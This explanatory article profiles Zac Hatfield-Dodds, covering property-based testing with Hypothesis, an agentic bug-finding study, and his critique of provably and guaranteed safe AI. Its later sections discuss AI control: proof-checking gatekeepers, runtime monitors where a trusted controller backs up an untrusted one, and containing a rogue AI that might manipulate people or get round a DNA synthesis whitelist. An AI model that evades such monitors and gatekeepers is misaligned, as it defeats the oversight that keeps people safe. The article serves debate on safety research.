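# Zac Hatfield-Dodds on AI safety engineering and doubts about provably safe AI

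## Hatfield-Dodds's career, software testing and research at Anthropic

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is an Australian software engineer and researcher. Hatfield-Dodds leads the development of Hypothesis, a library for testing Python programs, and is a member of technical staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. In talks and forum comments, given as personal views, Hatfield-Dodds has argued against plans to prove AI systems safe, notably in the talk "Formal Verification is Overrated", and has explained and defended Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk. The argument against those plans comes from software testing, in which engineers look for faults and seldom prove that there are none.

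### Career

Before Anthropic, Hatfield-Dodds worked at the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance (3A) Institute in Australia. Hatfield-Dodds's homepage describes the work as helping to "reimagine cybernetics for the 21st century". The practical question was how to expand the use of networked, learning machines in cars, hospitals and even elections without causing harm. Hatfield-Dodds was there by 2019, since the slides of a conference talk from that year carry the institute's logo.

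Hatfield-Dodds also worked on a PhD in computer science, on what the forum profile lists as "learning / testing / verification", and recalled in a later comment being halfway through it before joining Anthropic. It is unclear whether Hatfield-Dodds finished it. A December 2025 copy of the homepage does not mention a doctorate, while the forum profile still listed it as ongoing in September 2026. Hatfield-Dodds led Anthropic's assurance team by November 2023, according to *Zac Hatfield-Dodds on Property-Based Testing in Python* (2023), a long Software Engineering Radio interview that is also the plainest account of the testing work.

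Hatfield-Dodds has continued the open-source work in parallel, in spare time according to a 2025 speaker profile. David MacIver created Hypothesis. In a 2026 post for the testing company Antithesis, MacIver attributed the library's lead over its rivals to the "unreasonable amount of work" that MacIver, Liam DeVoe and Hatfield-Dodds had put into it. About 5% of Python users use it, according to an estimate in PyVideo's description of the 2024 talk *Hypothesis Levels Up*. Hatfield-Dodds also co-maintains Pytest, the tool that many Python programmers use to run their tests, and is a Fellow of the Python Software Foundation.

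Hatfield-Dodds has also spoken publicly on topics other than testing and AI. *Notes, Groups and Stars* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2025), a talk at PyCon US, the main American Python conference, covered exceptions and error handling, which programs use to report that something unexpected has happened. A year later Hatfield-Dodds co-chaired the conference's AI track, according to PyCon US's *The Future of AI with Python*.

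### One rule, tested and proved

Suppose one function compresses text by run-length encoding, which replaces each run of identical characters with the character and a count, so "aaab" becomes three a's and one b. A second function decodes the result.

An ordinary unit test checks one case. The programmer picks an input, such as "aaab", and writes down the expected output, which the computer compares with the actual output. Hatfield-Dodds told Software Engineering Radio that almost every good test suite contains some tests like this, but that they are tedious to write and are likely to miss the edge cases the programmer forgot when writing the code.

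Property-based testing checks a rule against many generated inputs, looking for one that breaks it. Here the rule is that decoding an encoded text returns the original, or decode(encode(s)) = s for every text s. To test this, the programmer no longer needs to know the correct encoding of any text.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. The same rule can serve as the specification, and the proof is short. The encoder reads one character at a time, keeping a list of finished runs and a count for the current run. The proof shows that, at every step, the finished runs and the current run together decode to exactly the characters read so far. This is trivially true before the first character. If the next character matches the current run, the count goes up by one and the claim still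 holds. If it differs, the encoder adds the old run to the list and starts a new one with a count of one, which also preserves the claim. The claim therefore holds after the last character, when the encoder adds the final run to the list, so the list decodes to the whole text.

That argument covers texts of every length, which no amount of testing can do, but it covers only what is in the rule. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the rule without compressing anything.

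The proof also has a gap, since its last step records a final run and an empty text has none. A test can expose the same gap. In an article for the Hypothesis site, *The Encode/Decode invariant* (2016), MacIver wrote the rule as a test for a published run-length encoder, and Hypothesis found that the encoder crashed on the empty string. MacIver fixed that bug, then deliberately deleted the line that resets the count when a new run begins. Hypothesis now reported that the test failed on "110". The encoder had correctly recorded two 1s, but because the count was still two, it also recorded two 0s, so decoding gave "1100".

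### How Hypothesis finds a small failure

The programmer describes the valid inputs, such as any text or any list of integers between zero and a hundred, using what Hypothesis calls strategies. Hypothesis then runs the test on inputs that fit the description, a hundred by default. According to *Sufficiently Advanced Testing* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2019), Hypothesis starts with any examples the programmer has required, then replays failures saved from earlier runs so that it doesn't miss a known bug by chance. It then generates new inputs, and if one fails, it looks for a simpler input that also fails.

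That final stage, shrinking, is why MacIver saw "110" and not forty characters of garbage. Shrinking requires a definition of "simpler", and it isn't obvious whether, say, a list is simpler than a dictionary. In the design Hatfield-Dodds described in 2019, every generated value comes from an underlying string of bytes, and Hypothesis compares those strings instead. The shorter string counts as simpler, or the one that sorts first if they are the same length. Hypothesis can then delete, move or replace pieces of the string and rerun the test, keeping any change that still triggers a failure. It can also cut the string in half and check whether either half still triggers one. Every edited string is a valid candidate because the random generator could have produced it.

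The process stops when no available edit makes the example smaller, so it may not find the smallest failure. For example, "001" would have been a smaller result than "110" under the library's own ordering.

### What a passing test leaves open

If a bug appears on a fraction p of inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently at random, the chance that every draw misses the bug is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the bug affects 1% of inputs, the chance that 100 draws all miss it is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it affects 0.1%, that chance is about 90%, and the tester would need about 3,000 draws to reduce it to 5%.

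Blind sampling can do far worse on a program that reads PNG images. The program rejects any file that does not start with the right four bytes, and random bytes match those about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so almost no random files reach the code where the interesting bugs are.

Hypothesis searches less naively than this, so the 37% and 90% figures don't predict its performance. Its maintainers have added heuristics that favour values likely to cause trouble, such as empty strings and lists. Since November 2019 it has also used swarm testing, which changes the odds of each choice from one input to the next. If a program can add or subtract, even odds will almost never produce fifty additions in a row, but uneven odds sometimes will, and overflowing a counter may require such a run. These methods also make the inputs unrepresentative, so nobody can use a hundred passing inputs to estimate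 how often the program will fail in use.

Another way to improve the search is to track which parts of the program each input reaches and build on inputs that reach new parts. Fuzzers, tools that run a program on many random inputs to try to make it crash, have long done this, and so did an early version of Hypothesis. The maintainers removed the feature. According to Hatfield-Dodds, it roughly doubled the chance that a given input would find a bug, but tests ran four to five times faster without it and so found more bugs in the same time. *Announcing HypoFuzz* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2021) introduced a separate tool that uses the technique in runs long enough to make up for the slowdown, such as overnight runs.

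These methods find bugs even in heavily tested software. Hatfield-Dodds told the 2020 Python Language Summit that Python's developers would find more bugs in the language itself if they used property-based testing. The Python Software Foundation (2021) reports that the response was positive but that little happened afterward. Hatfield-Dodds had more success with a generator of random valid Python programs. In the test releases of Python 3.9, which had a new parser, it found a bug that the developers treated as serious enough to block the release. After the release, it also found an input that crashed the interpreter. The developers have since added Hypothesis to their automated tests.

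Hatfield-Dodds grants that careful design, with heavy investment in formal verification and testing, can bring error rates orders of magnitude below those of ordinary software, "at orders-of-magnitude greater cost". He disagrees with advocates of proof mostly about where that spending brings any benefit.

### Safety properties as code

In an early forum comment on a post about careers in formal verification, Hatfield-Dodds applied the testing approach to AI, arguing that writing out safety properties in code is valuable even without proofs. It helps people clarify what they mean, and a computer can then search for counterexamples. Hatfield-Dodds added that testing and fuzzing tools are so much easier to use than verification "that people actually use them".

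Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the premise. Relying on safety properties written in a formal language or readable code seemed not that helpful to Shah, "because we just don't get such clean safety properties". Shah was fairly enthusiastic about a variant that involves training a model to recognise the property, assuming the model is good but not perfect, and fuzzing the AI system against it.

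The objection has force, because nobody has a rule for "does not mislead the user" as clear as the encode/decode rule, which fits on one line and leaves no doubt about whether a given text breaks it. Shah's substitute keeps the automated search but makes its results less certain. A reported failure may be the recogniser's mistake, and a recogniser with a blind spot will miss real failures.

Much of the software around an AI model can be tested against precise rules. Schemathesis, a tool for testing web services that Hatfield-Dodds helped build, can send a request while logged in as Alice, replay it as Bob, and check that Bob does not receive Alice's private data. This security property applies equally to a server that hosts an AI model. In 2023, Hatfield-Dodds said that Anthropic often used property-based tests where its code had mathematical invariants. Hatfield-Dodds made a looser claim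 about the behaviour of the models themselves, that the same ways of thinking help in exploring what advanced systems do and in making sure they behave well "in all or almost all cases".

### Research at Anthropic

Hatfield-Dodds has publicly presented the work of larger teams at Anthropic, including in an invited talk on the company's alignment and interpretability research at the 2023 Strange Loop conference. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a team paper on breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, also appears on Hatfield-Dodds's forum account. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that decomposing a model into components is "just the beginning", and that even after a perfect decomposition, researchers would still have to unravel the circuits and build up a larger-scale understanding.

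*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), a paper closer to Hatfield-Dodds's own field, examines whether an AI agent can supply the rules that programmers find so hard to think of. Hatfield-Dodds is the third of its four authors, with Muhammad Maaz, Liam DeVoe and Nicholas Carlini. They gave the job to Claude Opus 4.1 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The agent is a long written prompt. It tells the model to identify its target, read the source code and documentation, propose properties, write them as Hypothesis tests, run the tests, and report whatever appears to be a real bug. The model must also consider whether a failing test is itself wrong and whether a passing test checks anything useful. It may not base properties only on its own assumptions; each one needs support in the documentation, the comments or the way other code uses the function.

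The team ran the agent on 100 Python packages: 15 from the standard library, 15 well-known third-party packages and 70 chosen at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent produced 984 bug reports across 933 modules in 136.6 hours of running time. The run cost $5,474.20, or $5.56 per report.

To find out how many reports were valid, the authors had Claude score them all, dropped the bottom fifth, and randomly sampled 50 of the rest. Two authors judged each one. Their initial agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so they settled the differences by discussion. They found 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% both valid and worth sending to the package's maintainers. They then used a better scoring rubric to pick out 21 top reports, of which 18 were valid and 17 worth sending.

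Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug. That estimate is somewhat generous because it applies the 56% validity rate to all 984 reports, including the fifth they had set aside as least promising. If none of those were valid, the figure would be about $12.40. Even on their assumption, a bug worth reporting costs about $17. None of these figures includes the hours people spent checking, but they are still small sums for a defect in a widely used library.

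Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues sent five bugs to maintainers, who merged patches for three. The best of them was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. Samples from the Wald distribution can never be negative, but the agent wrote a test for this and found negative ones. NumPy's code was subtracting nearly equal numbers, which wiped out the significant digits. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, as *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* acknowledges. The researchers wrote the fix that NumPy accepted, which cut the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

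In the failure among the five, the agent decided that a function for computing the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, found years in which it did not, and reported a bug. The function works out Easter in whichever calendar the user selects but always gives the answer as a Gregorian date, which need not be a Sunday. The maintainers said this was intended. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide what the correct property is. The case is a small example of Shah's difficulty with AI, because the agent's search worked but the rule it was checking was wrong.

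Later work has tried to make the agents more dependable. In a second phase, the team ran the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly on ten important packages, added a separate agent to check the reports, and paid three experts to review the serious ones, which took about an hour per bug. In November 2025 the four authors released a version of the prompt for everyday use. In their announcement on the Hypothesis site, they warned that models tend to restrict inputs needlessly, for instance by capping the length of a list when the rule should hold at any length, and that telling them not to had not fully solved the problem. Such a cap can exclude the inputs that reveal a bug. *PBT-Bench* (2026) directly measures agents' skill at property-based testing, using Python libraries with planted bugs that the existing unit tests don't catch. The agent must work out from the documentation alone which rule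 the code has broken.

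## Hatfield-Dodds's objections to proving AI safe, and the replies

Several AI researchers want the most powerful AI systems to be proven safe as well as tested. Hatfield-Dodds thinks some of them promise more than is possible with proof.

### What the proposals would prove

The boldest proposal is in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI should act only where a proof shows that it meets human requirements. A neural network would first learn how to do a task. People, with AI's help, would write a specification for the finished system. AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary software and prove that the software meets the specification. The hardware would check the proof and run the software only if the proof was valid.

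The plan relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to an existing proof checker that is 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the AI system or the proof. The same rule would apply to physical devices, so drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines would also need proofs before they could operate.

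Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with general, human-like abilities. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way. The argument works when no proof exists, but engineers usually know only that nobody has found one, which would also be true if the system were safe but the proof were too long to find.

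*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader family of designs, known as GSAI. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors. Each design has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs change its surroundings, and the safety specification states which changes are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

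One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. The specification is a rulebook for driving, and the world model covers the car, the weather and other road users. The verifier has to show that the car will follow the rules in the situations the model describes, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit. In a version with a gatekeeper, a driving command takes effect only if it comes with a valid proof. While the car is driving, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold and hand control to a simpler backup if they don't.

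The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. For strong guarantees they want level 8 or above, which means at least knowing how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. Property-based testing, Hatfield-Dodds's specialty, is at level 3.

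### Four levels, with gaps between them

In a short talk on 23 October, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gave three reasons to doubt provably safe AI. Hatfield-Dodds presented them as personal views, said "I am not against formal verification", and directed the criticism at papers that "substantially over-claim".

The talk began with four levels. The first is properties, the things that should always or never be true. The second is the specification, which here means a description of what the system does. The third is the implementation, which does it, and the fourth is reality. For the run-length encoder, the property is that decoding undoes encoding. A specification would give the correct output for every text, the implementation is the Python code, and reality includes the memory chip that holds the result.

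Hypothesis skips the specification and tests the implementation directly against properties. Formal verification typically proves that the implementation matches the specification, but the specification may omit a property that matters, and the physical machine may not run the code as written.

Proponents know about that second gap. Omohundro gave an example in the comments under *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a post that lists research projects for the field. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one part of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows, so correct software can end up with corrupted data. Omohundro's answer is to extend the proof by including the physics of the chip in the formal model. Hatfield-Dodds expects each such extension to be very hard.

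### Model weights and interval bounds

The first objection in the talk was that model weights, the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour, are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

The arithmetic is also inexact. Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is. The chips that run large models may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so one input can produce slightly different outputs. A proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers is about a different system, and Hatfield-Dodds called its conclusions "completely irrelevant".

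Omohundro had already answered part of this in the comments under the Goldhaber and Omohundro post, where Hatfield-Dodds had raised the problem of unpredictable chips. Omohundro wrote that a proof can put bounds on the output without predicting it exactly. If the inputs lie within known intervals, a verifier can calculate an interval for the result of each operation in turn. The system is safe if the final interval lies entirely outside the unsafe region.

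These intervals can grow much wider than the true range of values. Omohundro's example was f(x) = x − x, with x between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the simplest method treats the two x's as if they could differ, so it returns an interval from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or [−1, 1].

Such errors can compound across the many layers of a large network. If each layer only doubled the width of the interval, 50 layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁵. The analysis might then establish only that the probability of the next word lies between 0 and 1, a vacuous bound because it is true of any model. Another commenter predicted this outcome for Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, and reported that intervals grow very wide even for tiny models on toy tasks.

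A verifier can tighten the bounds by tracking that both x's are the same number, or by splitting the input range. Cutting [0, 1] into ten equal pieces shrinks the answer for x − x to [−0.1, 0.1]. But with 100 inputs, ten pieces for each makes 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The commenter similarly said that tracking all the correlations would take exponential time. Omohundro hoped that advanced AI theorem provers would find better methods, but accepted that bounding a network this way might not be fruitful.

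Omohundro's main reply was that the gatekeeper doesn't need to understand the network. The AI can reach its answer by any method, provided it produces a program or plan with a proof that the gatekeeper can check. If it can't, Omohundro wrote, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Nora Ammann, another author of the GSAI paper, took much the same view in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann largely agreed that weights are intractable and said that GSAI seeks guarantees about the formal world model instead.

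This answer succeeds, and it was not invented to meet the objection. Tegmark and Omohundro had already written in 2023 that the software they wanted to deploy would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models looked too messy to verify. But the commenter who raised the Llama example thought that having a gatekeeper demand such proofs for every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

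### Whether the world model fits the world

The second objection is that a proof checked by the gatekeeper may show that an action is safe according to a world model, but someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds said this moves the problem around without solving it, and would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

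Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model used only to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need to predict the temperature. The model must be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do, even if it is imprecise. Any safety property that holds for all the behaviour in the model then holds for the real system.

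That reasoning is valid, so the dispute is over whether anyone can build such a model for a messy part of the world and keep it narrow enough to be useful. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but no one could use it to prove an interesting plan safe. Ammann offered Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot as a sign that simplified models can work. The robot trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it could beat most people. Ammann acknowledged that this simplification has no certified error bound. The example therefore supports the case for good approximations more than for sound ones.

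Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps should stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which the proof doesn't supply. Someone has to estimate it from evidence about the world, which is the task that Hatfield-Dodds said the proof had moved.

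They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that might do harm. People may also be unable to inspect an AI's internal model.

Ammann's second line of defence was runtime monitoring. If observations depart from the model's predictions, the system switches to a more cautious mode. In one such arrangement, a powerful but untrusted controller runs the system while a simple, trusted one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety a couple of steps from now. If that would be too late, the trusted controller takes over immediately. The proof is much easier because it doesn't have to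 cover the whole future.

Hatfield-Dodds was unpersuaded, and in a comment under Ammann's post in early 2025 called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible, or that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Hatfield-Dodds liked the plan for runtime monitoring, but saw no point in it for anyone who "believed that we had a guarantee".

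The last remark is unfair to the design. The guarantee holds if the world model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong, so there is good reason to want both. But the remark exposes a problem with the word "guarantee", which most people would take to be about the world rather than a model of it. Monitoring also needs a warning that comes before the damage and a safe state to return to. A power grid may meet both conditions, but switching off a DNA synthesis machine does nothing about a virus that has already left the facility.

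Hatfield-Dodds also complained that when advocates discuss feasibility, they say GSAI is for well-understood, closed domains and excludes things like natural language, but when they discuss importance, they say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged that the two claims often come from different advocates.

Ammann's post comes close to making both. It rules out chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do, and favours electrical grids and supply chains. But it also offers GSAI as a way to contain AI that might exploit human psychology. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that each answer is correct and unique. The AI could only give that answer or decline, which limits it to one bit of hidden influence. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit such a rule. Few useful pieces of writing,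 for example, are the only correct answer to a request.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Hatfield-Dodds's main example of an out-of-reach world model was DNA. According to the talk, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that synthesis machines should have to formally verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds likened this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what all human DNA does and the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

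In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro objected that they "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to determine which sequences are safe. They assumed that someone, such as a biosafety board, would draw up a whitelist of approved sequences. The machine would only have to refuse everything else, and the challenge was to stop a rogue AI from getting around it.

The 2023 paper does not mention a whitelist. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for biochemical design would not synthesize designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". Hatfield-Dodds combined these two statements, but "safe for humans" applies only to the design AI. A machine that checks for a board's approval could fit the second statement, especially as the paper elsewhere lets devices check cryptographic signatures. A whitelist is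 hard to reconcile with the first statement, since a design AI exists to produce things that nobody has approved yet. On the whole, the text supports Hatfield-Dodds's reading, though Omohundro may well have had a whitelist in mind.

The 2024 paper contains both a modest version and an ambitious one. Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early applications. But their worked example calls for a "bioengineering agent" that can verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structures relate to disease. The talk's objection applies fully to that example.

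A whitelist avoids the impossible task of modelling the biology by leaving the judgement to a board, but it would block every new sequence until the board ruled on it. Ammann suggested a middle option, in which a verifier would show that a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any pairing of a protein the virus makes with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. This is far less work than simulating a body, and it errs on the side of caution, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann admitted that the wider screening system built on this idea is too hard for current capabilities. The check also covers only viruses, whereas the worked example includes toxic chemicals.

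### Verified tools and the for-loop

The third objection was to the idea that people could use AI to write formally verified software instead of building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of verified software but argued that it cannot replace work on AI safety, because it won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and somebody has to deal with the risks that remain.

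The other reason is that an AI meant only as a tool won't stay one. A user can ask it for the best action, written as commands for a robot. A few lines of code can then send the commands, report the result to the AI and ask again. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a trivial for-loop" and said that, in a general sense, it was the only difference between a tool and an agent.

Omohundro replied under Ammann's post that there was no need to eliminate machine learning. A powerful AI could accept only formal statements of problems and return solutions with proofs, without having goals of its own or the freedom to take arbitrary actions. Omohundro agreed that it is easy to turn a tool into an agent with a loop, and said this was why the surrounding infrastructure needs gatekeepers. Such an agent still could not make a synthesis machine produce a forbidden sequence.

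This answers the objection only for devices that have gatekeepers, and not for harms such as persuasion that need no special device. Omohundro conceded that the task would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate, and that recent results suggested even models on phones might be capable enough to cause harm. If they are, the plan depends on getting secure hardware adopted almost everywhere, which is as much a political problem as a mathematical one.

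On competitiveness, Tegmark (2025) conjectured in *Provably Safe AI* that as neural networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into verified code. If so, the share that can't be converted, which worries Hatfield-Dodds, would shrink. It helps that AI has become much better at writing proofs since the 2024 talk. But a person must still write the specification, and nobody knows how to write one for many of the things people ask of a chatbot.

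### The guarantee and the case for funding

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the GSAI paper, and its authors thank Hatfield-Dodds for feedback. Hatfield-Dodds declined their offer of co-authorship. In a comment under the Goldhaber and Omohundro post of August 2024, Hatfield-Dodds strongly supported the research, provided it was one of several varied approaches to safety, but disagreed with many of the GSAI paper's central claims and found the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and overly dismissive of other approaches".

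The paper partly supports both reactions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their approach as one part of a portfolio and say that partial successes would be useful even if the most ambitious proposals fail. But they also argue that testing alone cannot provide adequate assurance for safety-critical AI, and the name they chose implies a guarantee. One GSAI researcher commented on Ammann's post that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if the approach is really one imperfect layer of protection among several.

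Hatfield-Dodds's objections most weaken the promise that AI can be proved safe. The world-model objection is the strongest, because a proof about the physical world can be no more reliable than the model it uses. The for-loop objection counts against Tegmark and Omohundro's hope of controlling AI by deploying only verified software, since others can deploy unverified software. The point about weights matters less, because both papers already describe a way around it.

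None of this shows that the research is a poor use of money. Ammann argued only that GSAI is worth serious investment, and a method that worked for power grids and critical software could justify that investment without guaranteeing anything about AI in general. In *January February 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI*, a newsletter for the field, Quinn (2025) wondered whether Hatfield-Dodds thought current funding was already too high, but concluded that the talk was probably a response to over-promising and tended to agree with it on that point.

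The criticism most relevant to funding came in the early 2025 comment, where Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware", a term for products that developers announce but never deliver. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that detailed papers and posts were not compelling, but that a demonstration project would be welcome, even if it meant losing a bet about a provably unpickable lock. Another commenter thought the label unfair because the GSAI paper was less than a year old, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and others were funding many projects, and no GSAI researcher the commenter knew of had promised significant results in 2024. Several had deliberately put conceptual work first because they expected better AI tools to make the building easier. That defence was reasonable at the time, but it grows weaker the longer the field goes without a convincing demonstration.

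## Safety as a property of whole systems, and the bets that test the disagreement

In the August 2024 comment criticising the GSAI paper, Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that safety "is a system property" and that the system includes the surrounding social and technical context. If so, a proof about an AI model or any other single part can't establish that the whole system is safe, because harm can come from how sound parts interact with each other and with people.

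### Working parts in a failing system

For the argument behind this, Hatfield-Dodds recommends the first three chapters of *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events that starts when something breaks, so they made the parts more reliable. Leveson (2004) agreed that this works well for physical breakdowns in fairly simple systems. But software doesn't wear out, and it can cause a disaster while doing exactly what its designers asked, so Leveson treats reliability and safety as different properties.

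One of the book's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and their sensors briefly signaled touchdown. Engineers knew the legs could do this, but the software's requirements treated the signal as a landing, so the software shut down the engines in mid-air. Nothing had broken, and a proof that the software met its requirements could have been valid.

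Leveson's method starts from constraints on the whole system, as the summary *System safety engineering* (2014) explains. An analyst then asks what enforces each constraint at every level, from valves to managers and regulators. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, one constraint was that methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, must never touch water. In 1984 water got into a storage tank, and the gas that escaped killed thousands of people. A proof about a valve would not have covered two other failures at the plant, where managers had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical cool and the flare tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service.

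None of this rules out GSAI. In the third chapter, Leveson writes that anything controlling a process needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe it. In GSAI, these correspond to the specification, the gatekeeper, the world model and the runtime monitors. Its advocates can fairly reply that they want to prove things about an AI system in its surroundings, not about the AI alone. But Leveson counts operators, managers and regulators among the controllers, so a world model would also have to include these people, whose own models of the process may be wrong or out of date.

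The same difficulty arises inside software. Hatfield-Dodds rejected the idea that a system built from understandable components must be understandable, because many bugs come from "feature interactions", a term Hatfield-Dodds credits to the computer scientist Pamela Zave. For example, call waiting and call forwarding can each work on a phone line, but if a second call arrives while the line is busy, both features may try to handle it. A commenter replied that simple parts still help a lot. If the time needed to check a system grows exponentially with its size, simpler parts lower the base of the exponent, and 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ is only about 21,000 while 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. This is a good argument for restrictive designs, but it assumes that simplifying the parts also simplifies their interactions.

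### The biology laboratory

Hatfield-Dodds challenged GSAI's proponents to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes "without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research". Esvelt, an MIT biologist, works on defences against engineered pandemics and on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations. Hatfield-Dodds gave no worked answer, but a few attempts show why the exercise is difficult.

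Suppose the specification says that no pathogen on a certain list may leave the building. The world model then has to include the building's doors, freezers, waste and staff, which is hard but imaginable. But the rule misses anything dangerous that isn't on the list, including anything new that the lab creates.

A broader rule might forbid making any organism that could spread its altered genes in the wild, which would block all gene drives. An animal normally passes a given gene variant to half its offspring, but a drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. With perfect copying, random mating and no harm to the animal's survival or reproduction, the share of gene copies without the drive squares in each generation. If the drive starts at 1%, that share falls from 99% to 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%, in nine generations. This rapid spread makes drives dangerous, but it is also the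 reason to study them as a way to control disease-carrying animals.

The specification could instead permit drives that die out, which Esvelt's group has tried to design. The verifier would then have to bound how far the animals migrate, how they mate and how the drive mutates, and someone would have to decide which ecological changes are acceptable. Research also leaves a lab as papers and DNA sequences, and the harm those can do depends on who reads them.

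A procedural rule is much easier to write, such as "no experiment starts without a biosafety committee's approval" or "a freezer opens only for two authorised people". Engineers might well verify the software that enforces it. But the committee now makes the difficult judgement, as the board would under Omohundro's whitelist for DNA synthesis. The proof is useful because it stops people from bypassing the committee, but it doesn't stop the committee from approving the wrong experiment.

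Hatfield-Dodds proposes instead to extend current techniques, combining experiments and other empirical work with formal verification, or "whatever actually works in practice". In the lab, threat modelling would mean listing how harm could happen, such as through a stolen sample, a mislabelled vial or an infected worker, and finding a control for each. Staff would run drills and monitor the air pressure that keeps germs inside, and engineers would use proofs only for parts with clear rules, such as the freezer lock.

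This is closer to how people manage dangerous facilities now, but less definite than GSAI. Hatfield-Dodds wants "appropriately high safety assurances" before anyone develops or deploys AI capable of catastrophe, but doesn't specify in the comment how high, or how to combine evidence from tests, monitors and partial proofs, while GSAI at least requires a number. In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates describe GSAI as a complement to current practice while calling that practice irresponsible and inadequate. Those claims are compatible, because an inadequate practice needs a complement.

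### A prize for one provable fact

Hatfield-Dodds had already looked for a way to settle the disagreement. In late 2021, Hatfield-Dodds offered $1,000 for solving a problem meant to be far easier than proving an AI safe. The offer was in a comment on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat with Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk.

EfficientNet is a family of image-recognition networks, and MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. The problem was to take an EfficientNet that classifies at least 99% of the MNIST digits correctly and find the largest possible change in the probability it gives to any digit when one pixel of an image changes by its least significant bit, for instance from brightness 200 to 201 on a scale of 0 to 255.

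Entrants had to prove their answer before 2023 without running the network or doing an equivalent computation. They could train their own network or set its weights by hand, as long as they kept the standard architecture and the accuracy. Trying every image was infeasible, since 784 pixels with 256 levels each make about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. Hatfield-Dodds later offered half the prize for a non-trivial bound, and also offered to bet that nobody would complete the proof by 2025 or prove anything loosely equivalent for a model like GPT-3 by 2040.

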